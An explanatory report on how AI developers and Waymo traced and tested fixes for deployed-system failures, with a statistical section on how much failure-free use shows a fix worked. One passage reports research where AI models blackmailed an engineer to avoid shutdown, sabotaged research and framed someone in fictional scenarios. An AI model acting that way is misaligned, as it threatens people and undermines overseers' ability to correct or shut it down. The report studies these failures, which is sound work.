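Anthropic offered more evidence than xAI or OpenAI. It gave the share of requests affected by the routing error on different platforms. It also showed code that reproduced the word-choice errors, and an engineer with access to the same kind of chip could run it. Outsiders could not verify the percentages, but they could compare the account with Anthropic's dated status log, *Model output quality* (2025). On September 9 the company declared two of the faults resolved, and three days later it found that one of them also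 affected Opus 3.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic promised tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes made in March and April 2026. The faults were different, but Anthropic's tests again did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. One change, a line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers, passed several weeks of testing before its release on April 16. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set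 of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20 and said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every future change to the tool's prompt.

### Why learned behaviour is harder to correct

Anthropic's engineers could find the faulty routing rule, change it and confirm that requests reached the right servers. Flattery emerges from training that combines many examples and reward signals, rather than from a line of code, so engineers usually have to infer its cause from patterns in the model's behavior.

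Finding the cause of a failure can take a lot of work, even when the failure is harmless. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

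That explained the Nerdy answers but not the others. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions through training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. It attributes this to the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, going back into the training data. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often even though it never had a Nerdy setting. So OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming tool.

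A company that traces a failure to its training data or rewards has to check every later model that used them, as well as the product that failed, because a harmful habit could spread to those models too.

New instructions and filters may suppress only the reported examples. To stop Grok 4 from calling itself "MechaHitler", xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because the first wording left a gap (Willison, 2025, *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*). Retraining can leave gaps too. Adler warned in Fortune (2025) that a model corrected for sycophancy may learn to avoid only the obvious kind.

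### Keeping test cases apart from the correction

An invented example shows how a company can mislead itself. A health chatbot sometimes tells people they can safely take twice the stated dose of a painkiller, and the company has 60 conversations in which this happened. Its engineers study 40 and set the other 20 aside unread. They build a filter that blocks dangerous phrases, keep adding phrases until the chatbot handles all 40 correctly, and then run three tests.

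| Test cases | Good answers before | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 conversations used to build the filter | 0 | 40 |
| 20 conversations set aside | 0 | 11 |
| 100 ordinary questions about medicines | 97 | 85 |

The perfect score in the first row was guaranteed because the engineers kept working on the filter until they got it. The 20 *held-out* cases, which were kept from the people designing the correction, better indicate how the filter will perform when new users phrase the question differently. It misses nine of them. If the engineers had used all 60 conversations to build the filter, they could have reported 60 out of 60 and believed that result. The last row is a regression test, which shows that the chatbot now refuses some harmless requests, perhaps from people who want to "double-check" a dose.

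Once the engineers read the nine failures and add those phrases to the filter, all 20 held-out conversations have become part of the correction, and the next test needs new ones. Near-copies cause a similar problem, so two versions of the same conversation should either both be held out or both be used to develop the correction.

All 60 conversations in the example came from people who noticed the error and complained. To test beyond these, the company would have to write new cases based on its theory of the cause, covering other medicines, other languages and longer conversations. Failure rates can also vary widely by topic. According to figures quoted by Willison, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. A sycophancy test made up of questions about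 work could easily miss the behaviour in both.

### Whether corrections generalise

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt to correct a fault in its own models. In 2025 its researchers found that AI models sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training models not to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

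The first training set, about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate set of automated audits, even though those figures make the fault look almost cured. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, so a reviewer who saw only the blackmail results would have passed it. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

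Training on examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma generalised better than training on scenarios resembling the test, even though the model itself was never tempted in the advice examples. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on the broader audit.

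Kutasov and colleagues also investigated the cause. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act. They suspected that the model was reverting to behaviour learned in its earliest training, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI. If so, broadening the safety training should help, even if the new material never mentioned blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training did substantially reduce the bad behaviour, even though the tasks didn't require tools. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI also helped, and the gains persisted through later rounds of training.

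These results come from one company's models and from artificial scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence about Grok or a driverless car. The results also don't rule out training on the failing cases, which the researchers consider reasonable for a narrow fault, such as a single known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Treating a broad fault as a narrow one is dangerous because the correction then removes the symptom that would have revealed the rest of the fault.

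### A minimum cause-and-correction file

Members of Congress asked xAI for parts of such a file in July 2025. One group wanted to know exactly what the company had altered, including the model's parameters, training data and fine-tuning, according to Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). Another asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released them (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*). With the gaps in the three companies' accounts, those questions suggest a minimum list:

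- a timeline of the change, the first warning signs, the hold and the correction, with the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools at each point
- the inputs that reproduce the failure, and how often the system fails on them
- the stated cause, the ablation results that support it, and the rival causes the company considered
- what tests and testers reported before release, and who decided to go ahead
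- the other products and later models that share the cause
- the correction itself, and whether it changes the model, its instructions or a filter
- failure counts before and after the correction on the original, held-out, varied and regression cases, and who chose those cases
- anything the company still cannot explain or reproduce

The file also needs to state when its evidence expires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues against presuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change. xAI's statement does not specify whether xAI used Grok 3 or its replacement, Grok 4, to re-run the threads that had gone wrong.

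## Waymo's return to freeways in 2026 and the repeat failures

Waymo changed how its driverless taxis handle closed freeway lanes three times in 2026, and after each change more of its cars drove into closed lanes. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Because recall law required Waymo to report the failures, outsiders can follow what happened after each correction, which they can't do from the accounts xAI and OpenAI published of their own failures.

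### Six entries in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five similar entries followed on April 19. The construction was planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about the closures before any car arrived. These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published.

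Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Waymo did not say where the restriction applied or when it ended. It must have been local or short, because Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways four weeks later.

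On May 18, seven of those cars entered lanes where construction was under way, this time by driving between cones that marked the neighbouring lane as closed. Better information about closed ramps would not have helped, because the cars were already on the freeway and had to interpret a row of cones. In an interview in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said their robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

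The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. According to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, the pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only areas where Waymo then offered freeway rides. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

The new hold was also harder to lift. Waymo had to identify the root causes and address them, whereas the April hold only required it to put certain measures in place.

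### The stated cause

Waymo attributed the entries to its software either "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the construction zone.

Software that misjudges which danger is greater has a different fault from software that fails to detect a lane closure. Suppose a truck drifts towards a Waymo car and there is open space between the cones. If the software ranks the truck as the greater danger, it may steer the car into the closed lane even though it has detected the closure. Engineers can correct that by changing the ranking. If the software has not detected the closure, a new ranking makes no difference, and engineers have to improve how it recognises cones, signs and barriers.

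Waymo joined the two explanations with "and/or" and did not say how many of the 13 entries involved each. It also left the form's separate field for the cause empty. The Phoenix entries appear to be recognition failures, since Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp signs. Waymo gave both explanations for the seven Bay Area entries, so it is unclear whether one fault was much more common than the other.

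### The June remedy

On June 1 a second internal body, Waymo's Safety Board, asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones. A week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, the only ones that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement, Waymo submitted its report on June 12, within the legal limit of five working days.

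Waymo began installing new software on June 16. The version of the report that NHTSA holds from the following day still describes the remedy in general terms and promises an update once Waymo has deployed it. The July 2 version is more specific. The new software was meant to:

- recognise freeway construction zones more reliably
- rank construction zones higher against other freeway hazards
- slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone
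- respond better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in one

Waymo also changed how it runs the fleet. It improved how it identifies planned construction zones and keeps cars out of them, and it gave its remote assistance staff more ability to act when a car enters one.

The first two software changes match the two stated causes. The other two limit the harm if a car enters a construction zone anyway, which is sensible because driving there at speed is the main danger. But both depend on the car detecting that it may be in a construction zone. If the original failure happened because the car didn't recognize the zone, it may fail to slow down for the same reason.

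Waymo reported no test results, and recall law did not require any. The filing does not give the number of real or simulated closures on which Waymo tested the new software, or the failure rates of the old and new versions.

### When freeway driving resumed

According to the July filing, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25 and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. News reports give a later date. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* describes robotaxis returning to Phoenix freeways first, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local news report, places the return in late July.

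Both dates are probably right, because a driverless car can operate on a freeway without a paying passenger, and Engadget was writing about Waymo's public service. Waymo most likely ran cars on freeways for about a month without public passengers, then reopened freeway rides to the public one area at a time. This is an inference, since no public account describes that month. If it is correct, Waymo's return was more cautious than the filing alone suggests, and passengers went without freeway rides for more than two months rather than five weeks.

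Waymo also expanded its freeway service from four areas in May to five of its 13 operating areas, including Austin, by November (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The sixth generation of its driving system appears to have gained freeway driving too, because Waymo excluded it from the June recall as incapable of driverless freeway operation but included it in the November recall. The June and July recall filings contain no evidence about either expansion.

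### The failures in October and November

The failures came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's report for the new recall, 26E086. At least eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That wording suggests the update did more to steer cars away from closures than to improve how they handled them. Soon afterwards, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

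Accounts differ on when those last three entries happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) referred to three Waymo cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates this to November 5 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026) cites the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and dates three entries that match the description to November 9.

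The Burlingame entries are much more likely to have happened on November 9 than on November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, places them in the previous week, which fits only the later date. The date matters because if the cars had entered the closure on the 5th, Waymo could have argued that the November 6 update had since dealt with the problem, but by the 9th that update was already three days old.

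The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly went onto the shoulder, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down. Waymo's June software had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected a possible construction zone. A moving line of police cars may have no cones or signs around it, so the improvement may not have applied.

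| Waymo's change | What it covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| After April 20 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them | Seven entries on May 18 |
| June 16 to 29 | New software, better identification of planned closures and more remote assistance | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| November 6 | An update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three entries on November 9 |

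It is hard to say whether the June remedy helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in April and May and 11 incidents from October 1 to November 9, but it has not published its freeway mileage for either period. Its fleet had also grown. Waymo's recalls of the fifth and sixth generations together covered 3,791 vehicles in May and 4,488 in November, an increase of 18%. The rate per mile may therefore have fallen while the total stayed about the same. The second count also starts on October 1, so it does not show whether there were incidents in August and September.

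Even so, the remedy had not removed the defect. Waymo also reacted more slowly in the autumn than in May, when it stopped freeway driving the day after the seven entries. In October and early November, its cars stayed on the freeways through eight incidents over five weeks, perhaps because no single day looked as bad as May 18. A stop rule set in July, such as a pause after any entry into a closed lane, would have halted freeway service at the first of those incidents.

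### California's restriction and its test for return

On November 11 the California DMV imposed the next hold, barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where workers and equipment were present. He added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries.

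Under Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, the DMV can restrict a driverless vehicle permit as well as suspend it entirely. The DMV added the freeway restriction to two of Waymo's permits, one for carrying the public and one for driverless testing. Waymo could still serve ordinary streets, and Potter reports that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A partial restriction suits a fault confined to one type of road. The company can still gather evidence on that road, and the regulator has an option between doing nothing and closing a service that makes half a million trips a week.

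Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their *operational design domain*, the conditions Waymo designed them to drive in. The DMV will then review the corrective measures and decide whether freeway driving can safely resume. The restriction will stay if the DMV finds remaining deficiencies or if new information points to a continuing hazard.

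This is a stronger gate than the federal recall process, because Waymo has to persuade a regulator before its driverless cars return. It also covers more than the reported fault, so a remedy that dealt with cones but left the cars trying to overtake police would not pass.

But the DMV has not published a standard of proof. Its statement gives no number of closures that the cars must handle correctly, no distance they must drive and no limit on errors. It does not specify whether simulation counts or whether anyone outside the department will see the evidence. Potter notes that the department has given no timetable either. The department may have good reason to stay flexible, since it cannot know what evidence it needs until Waymo has explained the cause. Without a published standard, though, Waymo cannot tell when it has done enough, and the public will not be able to tell whether the department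 has accepted too little.

The gate is also limited to California. Under the state's order, Waymo needs the DMV's agreement to return to freeways in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. Waymo announced on November 17 that it had paused freeway driving in its other markets too, but that pause is voluntary, so it could return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without a regulator's agreement.

### The two recalls of November 19

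Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, and Rivers reports that each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. When Rivers wrote on November 30, Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the recall over closed freeway lanes and was keeping its vehicles off freeways in the interim.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) attributes it to a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The company completed a software update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

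Waymo has limited use because of the closed-lane problem and will correct the software later. It corrected the software for hand signals before reporting the defect. It had used both approaches in earlier recalls.

### The school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a much fuller account of the cause than the freeway filing.

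Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a waiting Waymo car as blocking a bus, and the car moved off. Waymo recorded the first such event on September 22, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation the same month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

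Waymo installed a software correction between November 5 and 17, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Based on those citations, the correction appeared to work, since the last one came before every car had the new software.

Austin school district officials gave a different count, saying at least five illegal passes happened after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's list covered only citations it had traced to the fault it described. That would exclude a car that passed a bus for some other reason, even though it would be just as dangerous to a child crossing the road. A gate should therefore count every failure of the same kind, whatever its cause, and the company can argue afterwards about which ones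 its remedy was meant to prevent.

NHTSA's recall query into this remedy came only in November 2026, about 11 months after Waymo filed the recall.

The school-bus fault also resembles one of Waymo's explanations for the freeway entries. In both cases the software gave a reasonable aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way or avoiding another hazard, priority over a more important one. Waymo's engineers had found the school-bus error seven months before the Bay Area entries. Waymo should then have searched for other situations in which the software gave the wrong aim priority, but its filings do not mention such a search.

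### The flood recall

Waymo handled flooding by restricting when and where its cars drove. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo used weather controls and map changes that day to restrict driving at times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

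A limit on use can work before anyone understands the fault. Waymo could keep its cars away from likely floods without knowing why its software had driven one into water. How well the limit works depends on whether the company can tell in advance where the hazard will be. Freeways are easy to exclude because their locations are fixed. Floods are harder because a storm can cover a road that nobody expected to flood, and planned roadworks fall somewhere in between. In June, Waymo relied partly on knowing about planned closures, an approach that fails when a crew closes a lane at short notice. The complete ban on driverless freeway driving since November does not depend on predicting where hazards will be.

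### Waymo's replies and its safety record

Waymo has presented each hold and recall as part of its normal safety work. In June, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), it stressed that it had restricted freeway driving and notified regulators voluntarily. In November a spokesperson called the new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Wilkins. The company told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents".

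The June statement is partly fair, since Waymo stopped in May without an order from California and decided on the recall itself. But "isolated" is harder to accept for a failure that Waymo recorded 13 times in the spring and 11 times in the autumn. Three cars entered the same closure in one night or day, and seven cars did much the same on another.

Waymo also points to its overall record, which Potter gives as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. These large differences support keeping the service running on ordinary streets, but they are of little use in judging the freeway remedy because the figures cover only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 24 closed-lane events in 2026, so those events would not appear in either figure.

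## How much failure-free use is needed after a fix

Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, 2026, and listed no closed-lane incidents in the 98 days before October 1. Eleven incidents followed in the next 40 days. A reviewer at the end of September could reasonably have thought the June remedy had worked. A run without failures never proves that the failure rate is zero, but statisticians can calculate how high the rate could still be.

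### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance of failing, p, on each of n trials. Suppose too that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The chance of getting through all n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The upper limit is therefore about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

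*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Any failure during the test raises the limit. When n is large and p is small, the chance of seeing a given number of failures depends only on the expected number, m = np. The chance of no failures is e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). If the system failed once, the upper limit on m is the value at which those two chances add up to 5%, which is about 4.7. If it failed twice, the limit is about 6.3.

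| Failures in n trials | 95% upper limit | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence | The same, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 | about 6,600 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 | about 8,400 |

Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. For a subgroup, n counts only the cases in that subgroup. If a fleet of driverless cars drives a million miles without a failure but passes only 50 lane closures, the upper limit on its failure rate at closures is 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone reading a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers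 looked for them.

For very rare failures, the rule requires a very large amount of use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to US road deaths, which then occurred at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

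Fleets have grown much larger since then. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, puts Waymo's total at more than 170 million driverless miles by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper limit of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so the current version didn't drive all of them.

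### What still counts after a fix

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. Engineers change it after a failure, so somebody has to decide which earlier trials still count.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up this problem after one of them joined discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor had other protection, so the target was fairly modest, at fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 emergencies with 99% confidence. By exact calculation, demonstrating this requires 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure. If the software failed one, engineers would have to remove the fault, because a regulator would not accept a known fault in such a system. They would then need to know how long the next test should be.

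One proposal was to treat the corrected software as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it discards the earlier failure along with the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that even a system nobody improves will eventually pass if the test is repeated enough times. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the system has about a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so after 69 attempts it would more likely than not have passed at least once.

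An early failure may also be a sign of poor development or excessive complexity, and fixing one fault doesn't remove those problems. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the failure and all the trials before the fix. They start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then update the probabilities after each trial using Bayes' rule. With no failures, their method requires 4,602 trials, almost the same as the classical method's 4,603. With one failure, the required total rises to 6,635 trials, including those before the fix.

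They also propose a stricter target. Even with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, there is a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. An operator cares more about whether the system will get through its next period of use, so the stricter rule requires a stated chance of no failures in a stated number of future trials. For example, a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 emergencies also takes about 4,602 failure-free trials at the outset, but after one failure the required total rises to 9,229.

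The table below shows how many more failure-free trials each approach requires. The most lenient approach deletes the failed trial and keeps all the successes.

| How the record counts | Failure on trial 1,000 | Failure on trial 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the successes, drop the failure | 3,603 | 603 |
| Start again from zero | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| Keep everything, with a target for the failure rate | 5,635 | 2,635 |
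| Keep everything, with a target for future use | 8,229 | 5,229 |

According to the third row, starting the test again is too lenient after an early failure and stricter than necessary after a late one. The two approaches require the same further test if the failure comes on trial 2,033. Under the target for future use, the test after a failure is always longer than the original, even if the system failed on the last trial. A system that keeps failing may never pass, which Littlewood and Wright consider appropriate.

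Littlewood and Wright still count the failed trial after the fault is fixed, because nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the overall failure rate. They cite evidence that software faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how often they cause failures, so removing one may change the rate very little. An engineer might object that the trial should be excluded because the corrected system can no longer fail in the same way. This objection is stronger when a company has reproduced the failure and measured how many of the system's other failures share its cause.

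Even Littlewood and Wright's rules don't account for a fix that makes the system worse. Anthropic's August 2025 repair made its system worse by removing a workaround that had been hiding a second error. No amount of evidence gathered before such a repair can rule out the new fault.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Companies usually know something about a system before they test it, from design reviews, simulation or earlier versions. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires them to turn that knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires companies to specify much less.

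*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who can state only 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit that statement. The paper's method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test results.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, and wants to be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit put all of the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000. They put the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because an unacceptable system with that rate has the best chance of producing a clean run. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence is

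(0.8 × 0.9999^n) / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This reaches 99% after about 3,560 trials, roughly 1,000 fewer than the classical method requires. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs about 1,830 trials, while one who starts with 50% confidence needs about 5,100, which is more than the classical method requires.

So the amount of failure-free use needed depends heavily on the starting confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that, for driverless cars, fairly high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. After a public failure, though, a company can't rely on its earlier confidence, because the failure is evidence against it. The company has to justify its confidence again, and a tested explanation of the cause would help.

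The method can also transfer evidence to a new situation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that moves to new operating conditions. The assessor states how confident they are that the car will be no less safe there, and the calculation gives partial credit for the earlier driving. This credit levels off as the old miles accumulate. If the assessor is 90% sure that the car will be no less safe, more driving in the old conditions can't reduce the remaining 10% chance that it will be less safe.

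That framework assumes the software hasn't changed and leaves updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related research that carries evidence over to a changed vehicle by assuming the change is an improvement. After a fix, that assumption is usually disputed.

### What Waymo's 98 quiet days supported

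Waymo's 13 closed-lane entries that spring happened on three dates in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. The quiet period lasted 98 days, from June 25 to September 30. A reviewer on September 30 could have asked how likely that quiet period would have been if the June remedy had changed nothing.

If nothing had changed, an entry would have been equally likely on any of the 136 days in the spring and summer periods. The chance that all 13 would fall in the first 38 days is

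(38/136)^13

or about 1 in 16 million. That looks like overwhelming evidence of improvement.

But the 13 entries were not independent. Littlewood and Wright could assume independence because reactor emergencies are likely to be far apart in time, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too. Counting the three dates instead of the 13 entries gives (38/136)^3, or 2.2%. If the two Phoenix dates also had a common cause, there were only two separate problems, and the chance is 7.8%.

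Using the 38 days also makes the remedy look better, because that period begins and ends on days with entries. Waymo's public freeway service began in November 2025. If the count starts in the middle of that month, and there were no entries before April 11, the chance of seeing all three dates before the remedy rises to 28%. There is also some doubt about the count itself, because the recall report that NHTSA published mentions "other events" that Waymo's committee considered in May, but does not list them.

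The restart date matters less. Local news reported that public rides returned in late July, so the next table uses July 25 as an approximate date.

| Assumption | Days before the hold | Quiet days | Chance if nothing improved, counting 13 entries | Chance if nothing improved, counting 3 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway driving resumed on June 25 | 38 | 98 | 1 in 16 million | 2.2% |
| Count begins on June 29, when all cars had the remedy | 38 | 94 | 1 in 11 million | 2.4% |
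| Count begins on July 25, with public rides | 38 | 68 | 1 in 620,000 | 4.6% |
| As in the first row, but spring count begins in mid-November 2025 | 185 | 98 | 1 in 250 | 28% |

One incident in August or September, before Waymo's autumn count began, would raise the 2.2% in the first row to 6.9%. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the last three entries to November 5, not November 9, but this disagreement doesn't affect the quiet period.

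By the end of September, there was modest evidence that the fix had helped, but much less that it had removed the fault. By the rule of three, 98 days without an incident are compatible with an incident date every 33 days. In the spring, there had been one about every 13 days.

Littlewood and Wright's target for future use suits the decision Waymo faced. Under their assumptions, if a system has had j failures in a period t, the chance of no failures in a further period s is

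(t / (t + s))^(j + 1)

Based on the 98 quiet days alone, the chance that the next 40 would also be quiet was 98/138, or 71%. With the spring record included, there were three incident dates in 136 days, and the chance was (136/176)^4, or 36%. A reviewer who included the spring failures would therefore have thought another incident by November 9 more likely than not.

Waiting longer would have added confidence only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that incident dates came less than once every 100 days, Waymo would have needed about 300 days without an incident if the count started over, or about 740 if it still included the three spring dates.

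### Why the failures could return

These calculations use days because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage or the number of closures its cars passed. Days are a poor measure of exposure because a car can enter a closed lane only when its route passes a closure.

The freeway service in October also differed from the one in July. It had expanded to more areas and vehicles, so Waymo probably drove more freeway miles. Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system as well as the fifth. The software had probably changed too, since cars in production receive "the latest software release", according to Waymo's July filing.

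Roadworks change constantly, and crews arrange cones, signs and lights differently, so a fix may handle the arrangements that caused trouble in May but fail on others. A fleet could pass hundreds of familiar closures over a summer and then meet an unfamiliar one in October.

Chance alone does not explain the autumn incidents very well. If the rate had stayed constant from June 25 to November 9 and the 11 incidents had fallen on only three dates, the probability of all three dates falling in the last 40 days would have been about 2.4%, and lower still with more dates. This suggests that conditions changed, although choosing the periods after seeing the results makes striking patterns easy to find.

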